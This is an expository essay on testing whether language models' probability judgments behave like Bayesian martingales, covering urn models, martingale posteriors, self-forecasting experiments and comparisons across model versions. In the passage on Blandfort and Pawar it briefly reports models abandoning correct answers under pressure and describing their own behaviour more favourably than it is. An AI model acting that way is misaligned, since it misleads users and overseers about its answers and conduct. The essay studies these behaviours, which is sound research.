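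A model can satisfy the martingale condition without being exchangeable. Suppose its probability of recovery starts at 0.5, then moves halfway towards 1 after each "recovered" and halfway towards 0 after each "ill". Its next prediction is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.25, so the average change is zero, as it is from any other starting value. But "ill, recovered, recovered" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.625 ≈ 0.078, while "recovered, recovered, ill" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.125 ≈ 0.047. The model gives recent results far more weight than early ones, and a test for drift can't detect this.

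### An urn and the martingale posterior

Suppose an urn contains two red balls and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first ball is red with probability 2/3, which raises the probability of red on the next draw to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 2/4. The average of 3/4 and 2/4, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, is still 2/3.

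| First two draws | Probability | Share of red afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 | 4/5 | 12/30 |
| Red, blue | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 3/5 | 3/30 |
| Blue, red | 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6 | 3/5 | 3/30 |
| Blue, blue | 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6 | 2/5 | 2/30 |
| Average share | | | 20/30 = 2/3 |

The sequence is exchangeable, so "red, blue" and "blue, red" are equally probable. If the draws go on forever, the share of red settles at a value that varies between runs. These values average 2/3, but a quarter of them are below 1/2.

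Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) use this kind of simulation to measure uncertainty in *Martingale posterior distributions*. They argue that people are uncertain about a quantity, such as a drug's success rate, because some of the data are missing, since someone with results for every possible patient would know the rate exactly. A statistician can therefore fill in the missing results by drawing each one from her current predictions and updating those predictions after every draw. She then calculates the rate from the completed data. If she repeats this many times, the rates form a distribution, which they call the martingale posterior. For the urn, it is the distribution of the final shares of red.

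The martingale condition guarantees that the predictions converge and that their limits average to today's prediction, so the simulation adds no bias. When the sequence is exchangeable, the martingale posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, by an argument that Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, trace to the mathematician Joseph Doob. Fong and colleagues' method also works with predictions that don't come from a prior and likelihood, which makes it attractive for language models.

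Conditioning a model on its own sampled answers can distinguish two states that give the same initial prediction. A model may give heads a probability of 0.5 because it has concluded that the coin is fair or because it knows nothing about the coin. If it then reads its own simulated flips, its predictions should stay near 0.5 in the first case and spread out in the second.

### Coin flips, measurements and fevers

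Falck and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models up to 100 observations, told them these were independent draws from one distribution, and had them continue the list. In one task, the observations were flips of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of landing on 1. In another, they were numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1. In the third, they were short patient records saying whether the patient had a fever and whether the patient had a made-up disease, which affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the rest.

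Their comparison of the first and second halves of each continuation would miss a model that tends to repeat its last flip. Suppose each flip matches the one before it 80% of the time, and heads and tails are equally common overall. The two halves have the same average. But after a head, the next flip is a head with probability 0.80 and the one after that with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the flips are not conditionally identically distributed. Their second statistic is the average of each observation times the difference between the next one and a later one. It should be zero under the martingale condition. For this model, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, it is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.68) = 0.06.

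After 50 coin flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. More models failed on continuations of 100 flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued 100 flips with another 1,000, the share of 1s rose steadily. On the bell curve with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even on a short continuation, but the models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

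Short and long runs give different results partly because the longer test has more statistical power. For a fair coin and 200 continuations, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 0.014 with 25 flips and 0.007 with 100, so the longer test can detect a drift half as large. Falck and colleagues also point out that small failures accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in about 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100. The long runs show that these models were not exactly Bayesian, but they don't show that the models predict the next flip badly.

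GPT-3.5 didn't drift on the normal distribution, but that doesn't show that it was Bayesian either. The numbers it generated had a variance of about 0.71, although the prompt stated that the variance was 1. Any Bayesian who accepted the stated variance would predict a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread, so GPT-3.5 was overconfident.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the worst results overall. They were also the only models tested that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow users' requests. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made the problem worse, because the larger GPT-3 did better and is otherwise similar to GPT-3.5. When they trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, it came closer to satisfying the martingale condition but still failed some of the checks.

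### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable but argue that this matters less than it seems. They score predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the correct Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 0.5, and a model predicts 0.6 if it reads the earlier flips in one order and 0.4 if it reads them in another. Each prediction has an expected log loss about 0.03 bits higher than the correct one, but their average is 0.5 and has no excess loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected excess loss from using a single order is always the sum of the averaged prediction's excess loss and a penalty for not averaging.

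After 256 observations from a coin, the extra loss from using a single order was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging over orders reduced it to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, respectively. The researchers traced much of the order effect to the position codes that mark each token's place in the input. Small models they trained without position codes gave the same prediction for every order.

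This is a good defence of language models as predictors of data that someone else supplies, but it does not show whether their predictions would drift if they conditioned on their own samples. A model would incur an excess log loss of 0.020 bits by giving heads a probability of 0.58 when the coin is fair. If the error usually favoured heads, a model conditioned on its own flips would generate slightly too many heads, and its predicted probability of heads would gradually rise. If the direction of the error varied with the order of the flips, the errors could cancel. Log loss is the same in both cases, and Chlon and colleagues did not feed the models' own samples back to them.

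### Answering the same question a hundred times

Kim and colleagues tested the martingale condition on a task closer to ordinary use. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single list, with one letter on each line. After each answer, they calculated the exact probability of every option on the next line. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which covers common sense; AI2-ARC, a set of difficult science questions; and TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of a broad knowledge test.

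In an example with Llama, the average probabilities shifted sharply over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to a simulation's burn-in period, the early output that statisticians discard. Level averages are not enough to establish the martingale condition, as they acknowledge, because the coin that tends to repeat itself also has level averages.

They therefore also measured drift from particular starting points. They took a list of up to eight answers, compared the model's probabilities for the next answer with its average probabilities several answers later, and recorded the size of the gap. The gaps were largest near the start. Opposite drifts can't cancel in this measure. Errors in estimating the later probabilities can't cancel either, so even a perfect model would show a small gap.

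Drift fell when the list began with seed answers. Kim and colleagues got these by asking the model the question without mentioning a list and sampling up to five independent answers. They argue that the seeds show the model how uncertain it is and, on average, leave its final belief unchanged.

That second claim requires the seeds to follow the same distribution as the answers the list would have produced on its own, but the seeds came from a different prompt. The results for Llama show that this matters. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the option with the highest average probability was correct, and calibration error is in brackets.

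| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2 (0.2457) | 80.5 (0.1251) | 78.0 (0.1072) |
| List, no seeds | 46.0 (0.1763) | 62.6 (0.1623) | 50.0 (0.1273) |
| List, five seeds | 61.2 (0.1278) | 80.7 (0.1259) | 78.0 (0.1967) |
| After training, one seed | 62.3 (0.1229) | 81.5 (0.1943) | 78.0 (0.1139) |
| After training, five seeds | 62.2 (0.1568) | 80.5 (0.0845) | 77.0 (0.0674) |

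Without seeds, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 46.0% on TinyMMLU and by 28 points on CommonsenseQA. If seeds left the average belief unchanged, the lists with and without them would have been about equally accurate. Accuracy fell similarly for OLMo-3-7B, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model was also much less accurate without seeds than with five.

### Training the drift away

Kim and colleagues also trained the models to drift less, using what they call a self-consistency loss, which doesn't use the correct answer. From a given point in the list, they estimate the model's probabilities for two future answers, such as the next one and the sixth. They then adjust the model to bring the earlier probabilities closer to the later ones, which they hold fixed. If option A has a probability of 0.6 on the next line but an average of 0.4 five lines later, training pushes the 0.6 towards 0.4.

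They prove that a small enough loss makes the model approximately satisfy the martingale condition. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The estimates of future probabilities become accurate as the number of sampled continuations grows.
2. After training, the distributions for any two future answers are close, whatever the list so far. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is at most ε.
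3. The training has some chance of comparing every pair of future positions.

The predictable change in the model's answers is therefore at most a constant times √ε. By a standard inequality used in the proof, no option's probability can differ by more than √(ε/2) between the next answer and any later one. If ε is 0.02, for example, the difference is at most 0.10.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the second assumption, that the model already gives similar probabilities for near and distant answers. The theorem converts this similarity into another measure of similarity, but doesn't show that training will achieve it. Kim and colleagues also compared answers only up to six places ahead, whereas the theorem requires every distance. They justify this by noting that most of the drift comes at the start. Their experiments give some support, since training greatly reduced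 drift for both models, including drift measured ten answers ahead and on question sets they hadn't used for training.

A bigger concern is that the training targets the probabilities that the list settles on. Kim and colleagues treat these as the model's true belief, which it can't express immediately. But without seeds, the lists settled on answers much less accurate than the model's ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues meant the training to make seeds unnecessary, yet they report the trained models' accuracy only with seeds, and describe seeding as essential for maintaining it.

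The effect on calibration was mixed. With one seed, the trained Llama's calibration error on TinyMMLU was 0.1229, half the 0.2457 for the ordinary question, but its error on AI2-ARC was higher, at 0.1943 compared with 0.1251. With five seeds, the AI2-ARC error was lower than for the ordinary question. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift doesn't reliably improve calibration.

Some of these differences are probably noise. The paper sorts answers into 15 groups by confidence, so with 100 questions, each group has only a few answers. If confidence were spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model would still have a calibration error of about 0.11 by chance.

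Log loss improved more consistently. On TinyMMLU it was 5.49 for Llama's ordinary answers and 2.21 for the trained model with one seed, and it also fell on the other two sets. But the untrained model's list with one seed had an even lower loss on all three sets, including 1.05 on TinyMMLU. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking for a list with a seed, which stops the model from giving the right answer almost no probability, rather than from removing drift.

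### Belief or imitation

A woman with a credence of 0.7 in option A learns nothing about the question by writing "A". If someone asked her to list random draws from her credences, her probability of writing "A" on the next line would stay at 0.7. Each flip of a coin, by contrast, is evidence about the coin's bias.

Kim and colleagues prompt the model for this kind of list, instructing it to give each option a probability, draw every line independently and ignore its earlier answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would satisfy the martingale condition whatever it believed, and its martingale posterior would be a single point. Drift in the list may therefore show only that the model is bad at producing independent random draws.

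It is also unclear what quantity the martingale posterior describes when there is more than one limit. In a drug trial, each limit is a success rate that the company could discover by treating more patients. But a multiple-choice question has one right answer and no larger population of answers to discover. If option A makes up 50% of one long list and 90% of another, the difference may only reflect how each list happened to begin.

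Stability isn't good evidence of belief either, because a model that sampled its first answer and then copied it forever would satisfy the martingale condition.

The prompts also encourage the models to produce varied lists. Llama's includes sample lists that mix several letters, though Kim and colleagues say that the models use such examples only to learn the format. OLMo's forbids repeating patterns and tells the model to start again if one appears, which makes each answer depend on the previous ones. A model influenced in this way might shift probability from its preferred option to the others as the list goes on, even if its credence in that option has not changed.

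A tendency to vary its answers can't fully explain Llama's fall in accuracy, because spreading probability more evenly wouldn't by itself change which option was most probable. On at least 28% of the CommonsenseQA questions, Llama's list must have given the most weight to an option other than its ordinary answer. Llama may have been biased towards certain letters, in which case moving the same options to different letters would change the results.

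The results with seeded lists also look like imitation. With five seeds, Llama's accuracy on all three sets was within 0.2 points of its accuracy on the ordinary question, which is where the seeds came from. A model that just continued the pattern at the top of the list would produce the same result. A researcher could check this by starting the list with five copies of an option that the model considers almost impossible. If the model kept choosing that option, its probabilities would depend on the list rather than on a belief about the question.

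Kim and colleagues extended the method to written solutions by asking the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for many independent solutions to the same maths or science problem. Successive solutions became more alike on average after the first few, as measured by comparing numerical summaries of the texts. The prompt told the model not to copy its earlier solutions, but the measure can't show whether the model's view of the problem had settled or it was copying anyway.

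## Asking a model about its later self and comparing model versions

Van Fraassen's principle concerns what a person thinks of her own future opinion, but a record of a model's credences before and after reasoning contains only the opinions. A researcher can follow the principle more closely by asking the model what credence in A it expects to have after reasoning or reading more evidence, or how probable A is supposing its later credence in A will be 0.8.

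### Forecasting a later credence

To test a model's forecast of itself, she could use three prompts in separate conversations:

> Without reasoning first, give your probability that A is true.

> You will later reason about A step by step and report a probability. Do not reason now. If you did this many times, what would your average reported probability be?

> Reason about A step by step, then give your probability that A is true.

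To test the effect of evidence instead, she would replace the reasoning with, for example, three news reports about A. She runs the third prompt many times and takes the average. If b is the present credence, f the forecast and m the actual later average, then

m − b = (f − b) + (m − f).

The first term on the right is the change the model forecasts in its own credence, which the martingale condition requires to be zero. The second is the error in that forecast. Suppose b is 0.50 and m is 0.70. If f is 0.50, the forecast satisfies the condition but is 0.20 too low. If f is 0.70, the forecast is correct, but the model violates the condition by still reporting 0.50.

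Across many questions, she would report the average of each term and the slope of f − b against b, using a second reading of b to avoid the false slope that noise creates. She would also check whether f predicts m with a smaller squared error than b does. If it doesn't, the forecast contains no useful information about the later credence beyond what the present credence provides.

The first two prompts differ in wording, and this alone could make f differ from b. As a control, she can ask the model what number it would give if someone immediately repeated the first question. Nothing happens in between, so any gap comes from the wording.

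A model can pass without knowing its eventual answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested models on parity, the task of finding whether a count is odd or even. A probe for the final answer stayed near 0.5 until the model had almost finished counting, then rose above 0.9. Before it starts, such a model should have a credence of 0.5 in "odd" and expect its later credence to be close to either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. A researcher can record that expectation by asking the model how likely its later credence is to fall in each of several ranges.

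Several studies already collect a similar pair of numbers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks models how likely they are to solve a problem before letting them attempt it, and after they answer, how likely their answer is to be correct. The first number is a forecast of whether the answer will be correct, so it should match the average of the second. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asks for a similar estimate after every step of a programming task.

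*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence was better calibrated after solving a problem than before. A predictor using only activations from before the answer recovered much of the improvement. This suggests that part of the change in stated confidence was predictable from information the model had already computed, though it may not have been able to put that information into words.

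### What models know about their later answers

The closest published experiment to the first test is by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They gave models 196 two-option ethical dilemmas and asked for the probability of choosing each option. Each model answered immediately, after reasoning, and as a forecast of what its "future self will output after reasoning". They averaged ten runs of each type of answer. For GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned answer than the immediate answer was.

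Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its own later decisions. If so, the result also violates the martingale condition, at least in form. The forecast had to differ from the immediate answer to be closer to the reasoned one, so the model predicted a change that it hadn't made.

But their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises extreme answers. If the reasoned probability is 0.60, the divergence is 1.18 for an immediate answer of 0.99 but only 0.02 for a forecast of 0.50, so a model that always forecast 0.50 would seem to predict its own reasoned answers well. The forecasting prompt may also have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, this prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, and the researchers suggest that it led to a broader analysis. Finally, the probability of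 choosing an action is not a credence in a factual claim.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a different kind of self-knowledge and found little of it. They asked 12 models to predict how often each would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions' average correlation with the models' behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their behaviour, and other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

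A researcher testing self-forecasts should also ask the model to forecast the later credence of a typical AI system, and ask a different model to forecast the first model's later credence. If these forecasts are as accurate as the self-forecasts, the model's success comes from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that models described their own behaviour more favourably than that of a generic agent. A model might similarly predict that it will be more open-minded or better calibrated than it turns out to be.

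Some models' credences change little with reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters. Its stated confidence was much the same with and without reasoning, and its immediate answer matched its usual reasoned one on 67% of questions. A model like this could forecast its later credence well by repeating its present one, so the test needs questions on which reasoning or evidence changes the model's credence.

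Training can improve self-prediction. In *Looking Inward* (2024), GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting properties of its own responses rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after training on 30,000 examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. In a separate test, the trained models were also substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, which is close to predicting how evidence would change a credence.

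However, training also changes the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own answers, then measured their behaviour again. All four models' behaviour had changed, Llama-3.3-70B's the most. They say that the trained Llama partly describes how it behaved before training, but the correlations they report, as labelled, show that its descriptions match its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). A researcher has to measure b and m again after any such training.

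The skill doesn't always transfer to other kinds of self-prediction. Training Llama to predict single responses raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that when models were trained to predict whether they would be right, their predictions on unfamiliar questions tracked how consistent their answers were. Tracking consistency is a flaw in a measure of accuracy, but it is close to what a self-forecast requires.

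### Supposing that the later credence is 0.8

For the second test, the researcher asks a deference question:

> Suppose that after reading the main news reports up to 1 March 2027, you will report a probability between 0.75 and 0.85 that A is true. On that supposition, how probable is A?

She repeats this for other ranges and records the answer, c, for each midpoint r. Reflection requires c to be approximately r, and Briggs uses D for the gap r − c. She should leave out ranges that the model considers impossible, because the principle does not cover them, as Cieśliński and colleagues make explicit in their formal version. A model that supposes it will become confident that 2 + 2 = 5 should suspect a malfunction.

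Together, the two tests can distinguish a wrong self-forecast from a lack of self-trust. Each model in this table has a present credence of 0.50 and assigns equal probability to its two possible later credences.

| Diagnosis | Later credences it expects | Credence in A, supposing each | Actual later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Wrong self-forecast | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.70 |
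| Lack of self-trust | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Incoherent answers | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model that lacks self-trust expects its credence to rise by 0.20 and discounts the rise completely. Its answers are coherent and may be justified. The model in the last row trusts its later credence but expects it to average 0.70, so its credence in A should already be 0.70. The researcher can detect this inconsistency without measuring the later credence.

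A model might also answer 0.8 just because the prompt contains 0.8. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and tested three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Even a dog's hint raised the probability of the suggested answer. A friend's hint had nearly the same effect, and a professor's had a larger one.

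In another test, two of the models were told how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right with probability q and otherwise picks a wrong option at random should multiply the odds of its suggestion by 3q / (1 − q). If q is 0.70, the odds should rise sevenfold, and if q is 0.25, they shouldn't change. Both models moved substantially towards the suggestion when q was 0.25, and even when they were told that the source was never right. A question about deference to a later self therefore needs controls, such as asking the model to suppose that a random number generator will produce 0.8. Only movement towards the later self's credence beyond the movement in the control is evidence of trust.

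The researcher should also try values above and below the present credence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's response to advice with that of an ideal Bayesian. The model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the ideal Bayesian would after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. A model with this bias could seem to trust its later self only when the two disagree.

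A model's later credence already takes account of everything behind its current one, so the model should not treat it as independent advice. If a model has a credence of 0.70 in A and supposes that its later credence will be 0.80, its credence in A under that supposition should be 0.80. If it instead treated the 0.80 as a second opinion based on separate evidence, it would multiply odds of 7 to 3 by odds of 4 to 1 and arrive at about 0.90. An answer near 0.90 would indicate double counting, which is a different error from distrusting the later self.

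The prompt must also specify what will happen in the meantime, because some changes in belief are not trustworthy. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. A model with sensible self-trust might accept a credence of 0.8 from a later self that had checked reliable sources, but discount it from one that had just been through a long argument.

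### Nordhaus's test and a design for model versions

Apparently no one has published results from asking a model these questions about its successor, or from testing whether credences drift predictably from one version to the next. What follows is therefore a proposal, but economists have long used a similar test on human forecasters.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined repeated forecasts of the same quantity, such as a year's economic growth. If each forecast uses all the information in the earlier ones, past revisions can't predict the next revision. Suppose a forecaster lowers her growth forecast from 2.0% to 1.6%, and such cuts are usually followed by another cut of 0.2 points. She should have gone straight to 1.4%. The correlation between successive revisions was positive in 50 of the paper's 51 tests, as we would expect if forecasters respond to news too slowly.

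Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, extend this approach from single numbers to probability distributions. They prove that a series of forecasts is calibrated, given all the forecasts so far, exactly when the series is a martingale and remains one after the outcome is added at the end. Without the outcome, a researcher can test only whether the forecasts themselves form a martingale.

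A researcher could adapt the method to model versions as follows.

1. She writes a bank of questions with fixed deadlines before the newer version's training data ends, and keeps every question.
2. She gives each version the same prompts, with the same stated date and no web search, and averages several replies. She has to state the date because *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the year a model implicitly assumes often differs from the year its training data ends.
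3. She regresses the change in credence between versions on the older version's credence, and reports both the slope and the intercept.
4. With three or more versions, she also runs Nordhaus's test, by checking whether the first change predicts the second.
5. She asks the older version to forecast the newer one's credence, then asks a deference question: "Suppose a later version of you, trained on data up to September 2026, gives A a probability of 0.8. On that supposition, how probable is A?"

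The fourth step needs two separate readings of the middle version, because noise in a shared reading would create a spurious negative correlation between the earlier and later changes. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the true changes are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.15, the measured correlation would be about −0.24.

Economists have also used the third step's method. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to early estimates of US national output could not be forecast. The early estimates were still very inaccurate. When an estimate showed no growth in a quarter, the 80% range for the final annual rate ran from −2.8% to +2.8%. A model version could likewise pass this test even if its credences carried very little information about the right answers.

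A developer releases only a few versions of a model, whereas Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had about 1,200 forecast adjustments. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows how to pool forecasts of different events when there are only a few forecasts of each. A researcher could pool many questions in the same way, as long as she accounts for the connections between them.

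### Four ways the comparison can mislead

**Changes in expression.** Developers change how a model responds as well as what it knows. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that ending a question with a confident "right?" instead of asking it neutrally raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect also went from positive to negative in most of the other model families. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), newer releases tended to give more conventional one-word answers, so a credence estimated from repeated answers could become more extreme without any change in belief.

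Asking about both A and its negation, in several neutral wordings, would remove some of this effect. The researcher could also add questions about obscure facts from long ago, on which newer data should have little bearing. If the credences on these questions change in the same way as the rest, recent evidence is probably not the cause. The later model may have learned old facts better, or it may express its credences differently.

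A cleaner comparison would hold the later training fixed. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with knowledge cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Every version learned to follow instructions from the same examples, filtered to exclude anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999. But the models are weak. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small 2024 model, only 13% to 17% of the time, so their stated probabilities may not mean much.

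**Correlated questions.** A comparison of two model versions covers only one stretch of history, however many questions the researcher asks. Suppose 400 of her questions depend on whether a pandemic begins, which has a probability of 0.05. The older version gives each a credence of 0.10, which would rise to 0.90 in a pandemic and fall to about 0.06 without one. These numbers satisfy the martingale condition. But if no pandemic begins, as is likely, all 400 credences fall by about 0.04, and the researcher finds an apparently significant drift.

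Rewording half the questions as their negations would bring the average change to zero, but the slope would be about 0.10, because credences of 0.10 would fall by 0.04 and credences of 0.90 would rise by 0.04. Resampling groups of questions can't fix this if one event affects most of the questions. She needs pairs of versions that cover many different periods.

**Questions from the news.** Suppose the older version correctly gives each of 1,000 possible events a credence of 0.05, and 50 of them happen. A researcher who writes her questions afterwards might take those 50 from the headlines and add 50 that didn't happen. On these 100 questions, the older version's average credence is 0.05 and that of the newer version, which has learned the outcomes, is about 0.50, although neither has made a mistake. Yuan and colleagues paired each forecasting question with a later news item, so a question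 bank built this way would leave out questions on which nothing newsworthy happened. Researchers can avoid this bias by writing all the questions before the outcomes are known.

**A new version may not be the old model plus new evidence.** Wilkinson and Ferro's result requires each forecast to use at least the information behind the earlier ones, but a new version may have a different design and different training data, and it may lose knowledge that the old one had. In a test of ChronoGPT-Instruct, researchers gave each version a list of US presidents and asked it to complete the final name. For the president who took office in 2009, the versions with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 all answered Barack Obama. Every later version began its answer with "George W.", although it could also draw on text from those earlier years.

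Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, notes that a common way of interpreting regressions on forecast revisions in economics assumes that forecasters don't change how they turn information into forecasts. Developers deliberately change how language models do this with almost every release. Predictable drift between versions therefore shows that a simple rule could have moved the older version's credences closer to the newer one's, not that the older version was incoherent. Applying that rule would be an improvement only if the newer credences are better.

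### When an older version should defer

Two versions of a model are more like Christensen's married couple than like one person at two times, so van Fraassen's argument that a person must stand behind her own commitments has little force for them. Any reason for the older version to defer to the newer one has to come from the newer one's information and the quality of its reasoning.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* explains that van Fraassen's argument works when an agent starts with a fixed set of possibilities and changes its credences by conditioning on new evidence. A successor that kept all the older version's relevant information, added more and responded to it correctly would meet these conditions, so the older version should adopt the successor's credence. A question about an election held after the older version's training data ended comes close to this case, because the newer version's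 training data may include the result.

A model should not assume that a newer version is better at everything. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases on 14 pairs of survey questions. The two older releases predicted the sign of the relation correctly for 13 pairs and the newest for only 10. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result gives no support for deferring to a model just because it is newer. Models may also be able to predict some things about their successors. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that some can predict how a change in code will affect a training run's error, though this is far from predicting what the resulting model will believe.

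A researcher can test whether an older version defers sensibly by varying the description of its successor. The older version should defer more to a successor trained on another year of data than to one trained on the same data to sound more confident. It should also account for any information it has that the successor lacks. Suppose the older version's prompt contains a confidential test result that is four times as likely if A is true as if A is false. If a successor without this result gives A a probability of 0.5, and the successor's evidence is independent of the test, the older version's credence in A should be 0.8.

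## What a failed check reveals and what a passed check leaves open

Suppose a researcher asks a model many questions about one topic, before and after it reads and reasons about some reports. Its average credence rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and she has enough questions to rule out chance. She still doesn't know which credence to rely on. The rise has at least five possible causes, and she can test for each by changing one part of the procedure.

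| Possible cause | What she changes | Result if this is the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| The readout changed | She takes the first reading with the later prompt, after neutral text of the same length | The first reading is already 0.70 |
| The model lost information | She repeats the early evidence just before the last question | The last reading returns to 0.50 |
| Pressure or role-play distorted the later answers | She gives a fresh copy of the model the same facts without the pressure or the role | The last reading returns to 0.50 |
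| The opening answer ignored what the model knew | She adds facts that the model recalled in a separate conversation | The first reading is already 0.70 |
| The model had wrong expectations about the evidence | She generates the evidence herself and tells the model the true probabilities | The last reading averages 0.50 |

Several causes may act at once, so each change may remove only part of the rise.

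### Faults in the readout

Readout faults are easy to miss. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, read credences from the first token of each model's answer and found three such faults. The letter for one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. A template for reasoning models took up the first token of the answer. Answers in a numbered format hardly agreed with answers in other formats, and flipped after an irrelevant preamble. Dragonevskiy was already excluding questions on which the permitted answers had little total probability, but this exclusion caught none of the faults. Dragonevskiy discovered them only because the same proposition received different credences in different formats.

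The two readings should also come from the same kind of conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that beliefs collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all the options sum to 1, but that the stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within a single dialogue. A researcher who compares a reading collected one way with a reading collected the other way could mistake this difference for drift.

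Measuring the model's beliefs in a second way provides another control. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests how well models update in games, once using the beliefs they state and once using beliefs that a probe reads from their activations. If only the stated beliefs drift, the problem may be in how the model reports its beliefs, though the probe may also have missed a real change.

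Philosophers usually assume that a person's answers express her opinions. Their closest example of a faulty readout is van Fraassen's sleep-talker, whose words aren't evidence of what she believes. If a faulty readout makes a model's measured credences drift, that is a reason to distrust the measurement rather than either credence.

### Which credence to distrust

If the model has lost information, its later credence is less trustworthy than its earlier one. The man who will forget his spaghetti dinner and the traveller who reaches Shangri-la both lose information. Chai and colleagues' forecasting agents can lose any fact that they leave out of a summary.

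The later credence also deserves less trust if someone has pressed the model to change its mind or asked it to play a role. In the examples of the drug LSQ and the sirens' song, a person can likewise foresee that her belief will change but has no reason to think the change will bring her closer to the truth. The researcher's control condition should remove the insistence but keep any real arguments, since those are evidence.

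A change of style can have a similar effect. In an example based on one of Dragonevskiy's theorems, a model learns from two authors who write equally often. One always asserts A and writes formally 70% of the time, while the other always denies A and writes formally 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A a probability of 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in an informal one. If a user starts formally and then relaxes, the model's credence in A will fall by 0.4, although nobody has offered a reason to doubt A. Training on more text from the same authors would not remove this difference. Neither credence is more trustworthy than the other, since both depend on how the user happens to write.

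When the first answer did not draw on the model's knowledge, the earlier credence is usually the worse one. The model is then like the woman who expects to find the square root of 289 by thinking, or like Einstein before he worked out Mercury's orbit. For the control, the researcher should ask for equal numbers of facts for and against A, because one-sided recall could raise the credence by itself. If the credence stays at 0.50 after the model lists these facts and rises only after it writes an argument, the argument may have raised the credence further than the model's knowledge supports. This control suits factual questions better than mathematical ones, where the model may need to work through an argument to use its knowledge.

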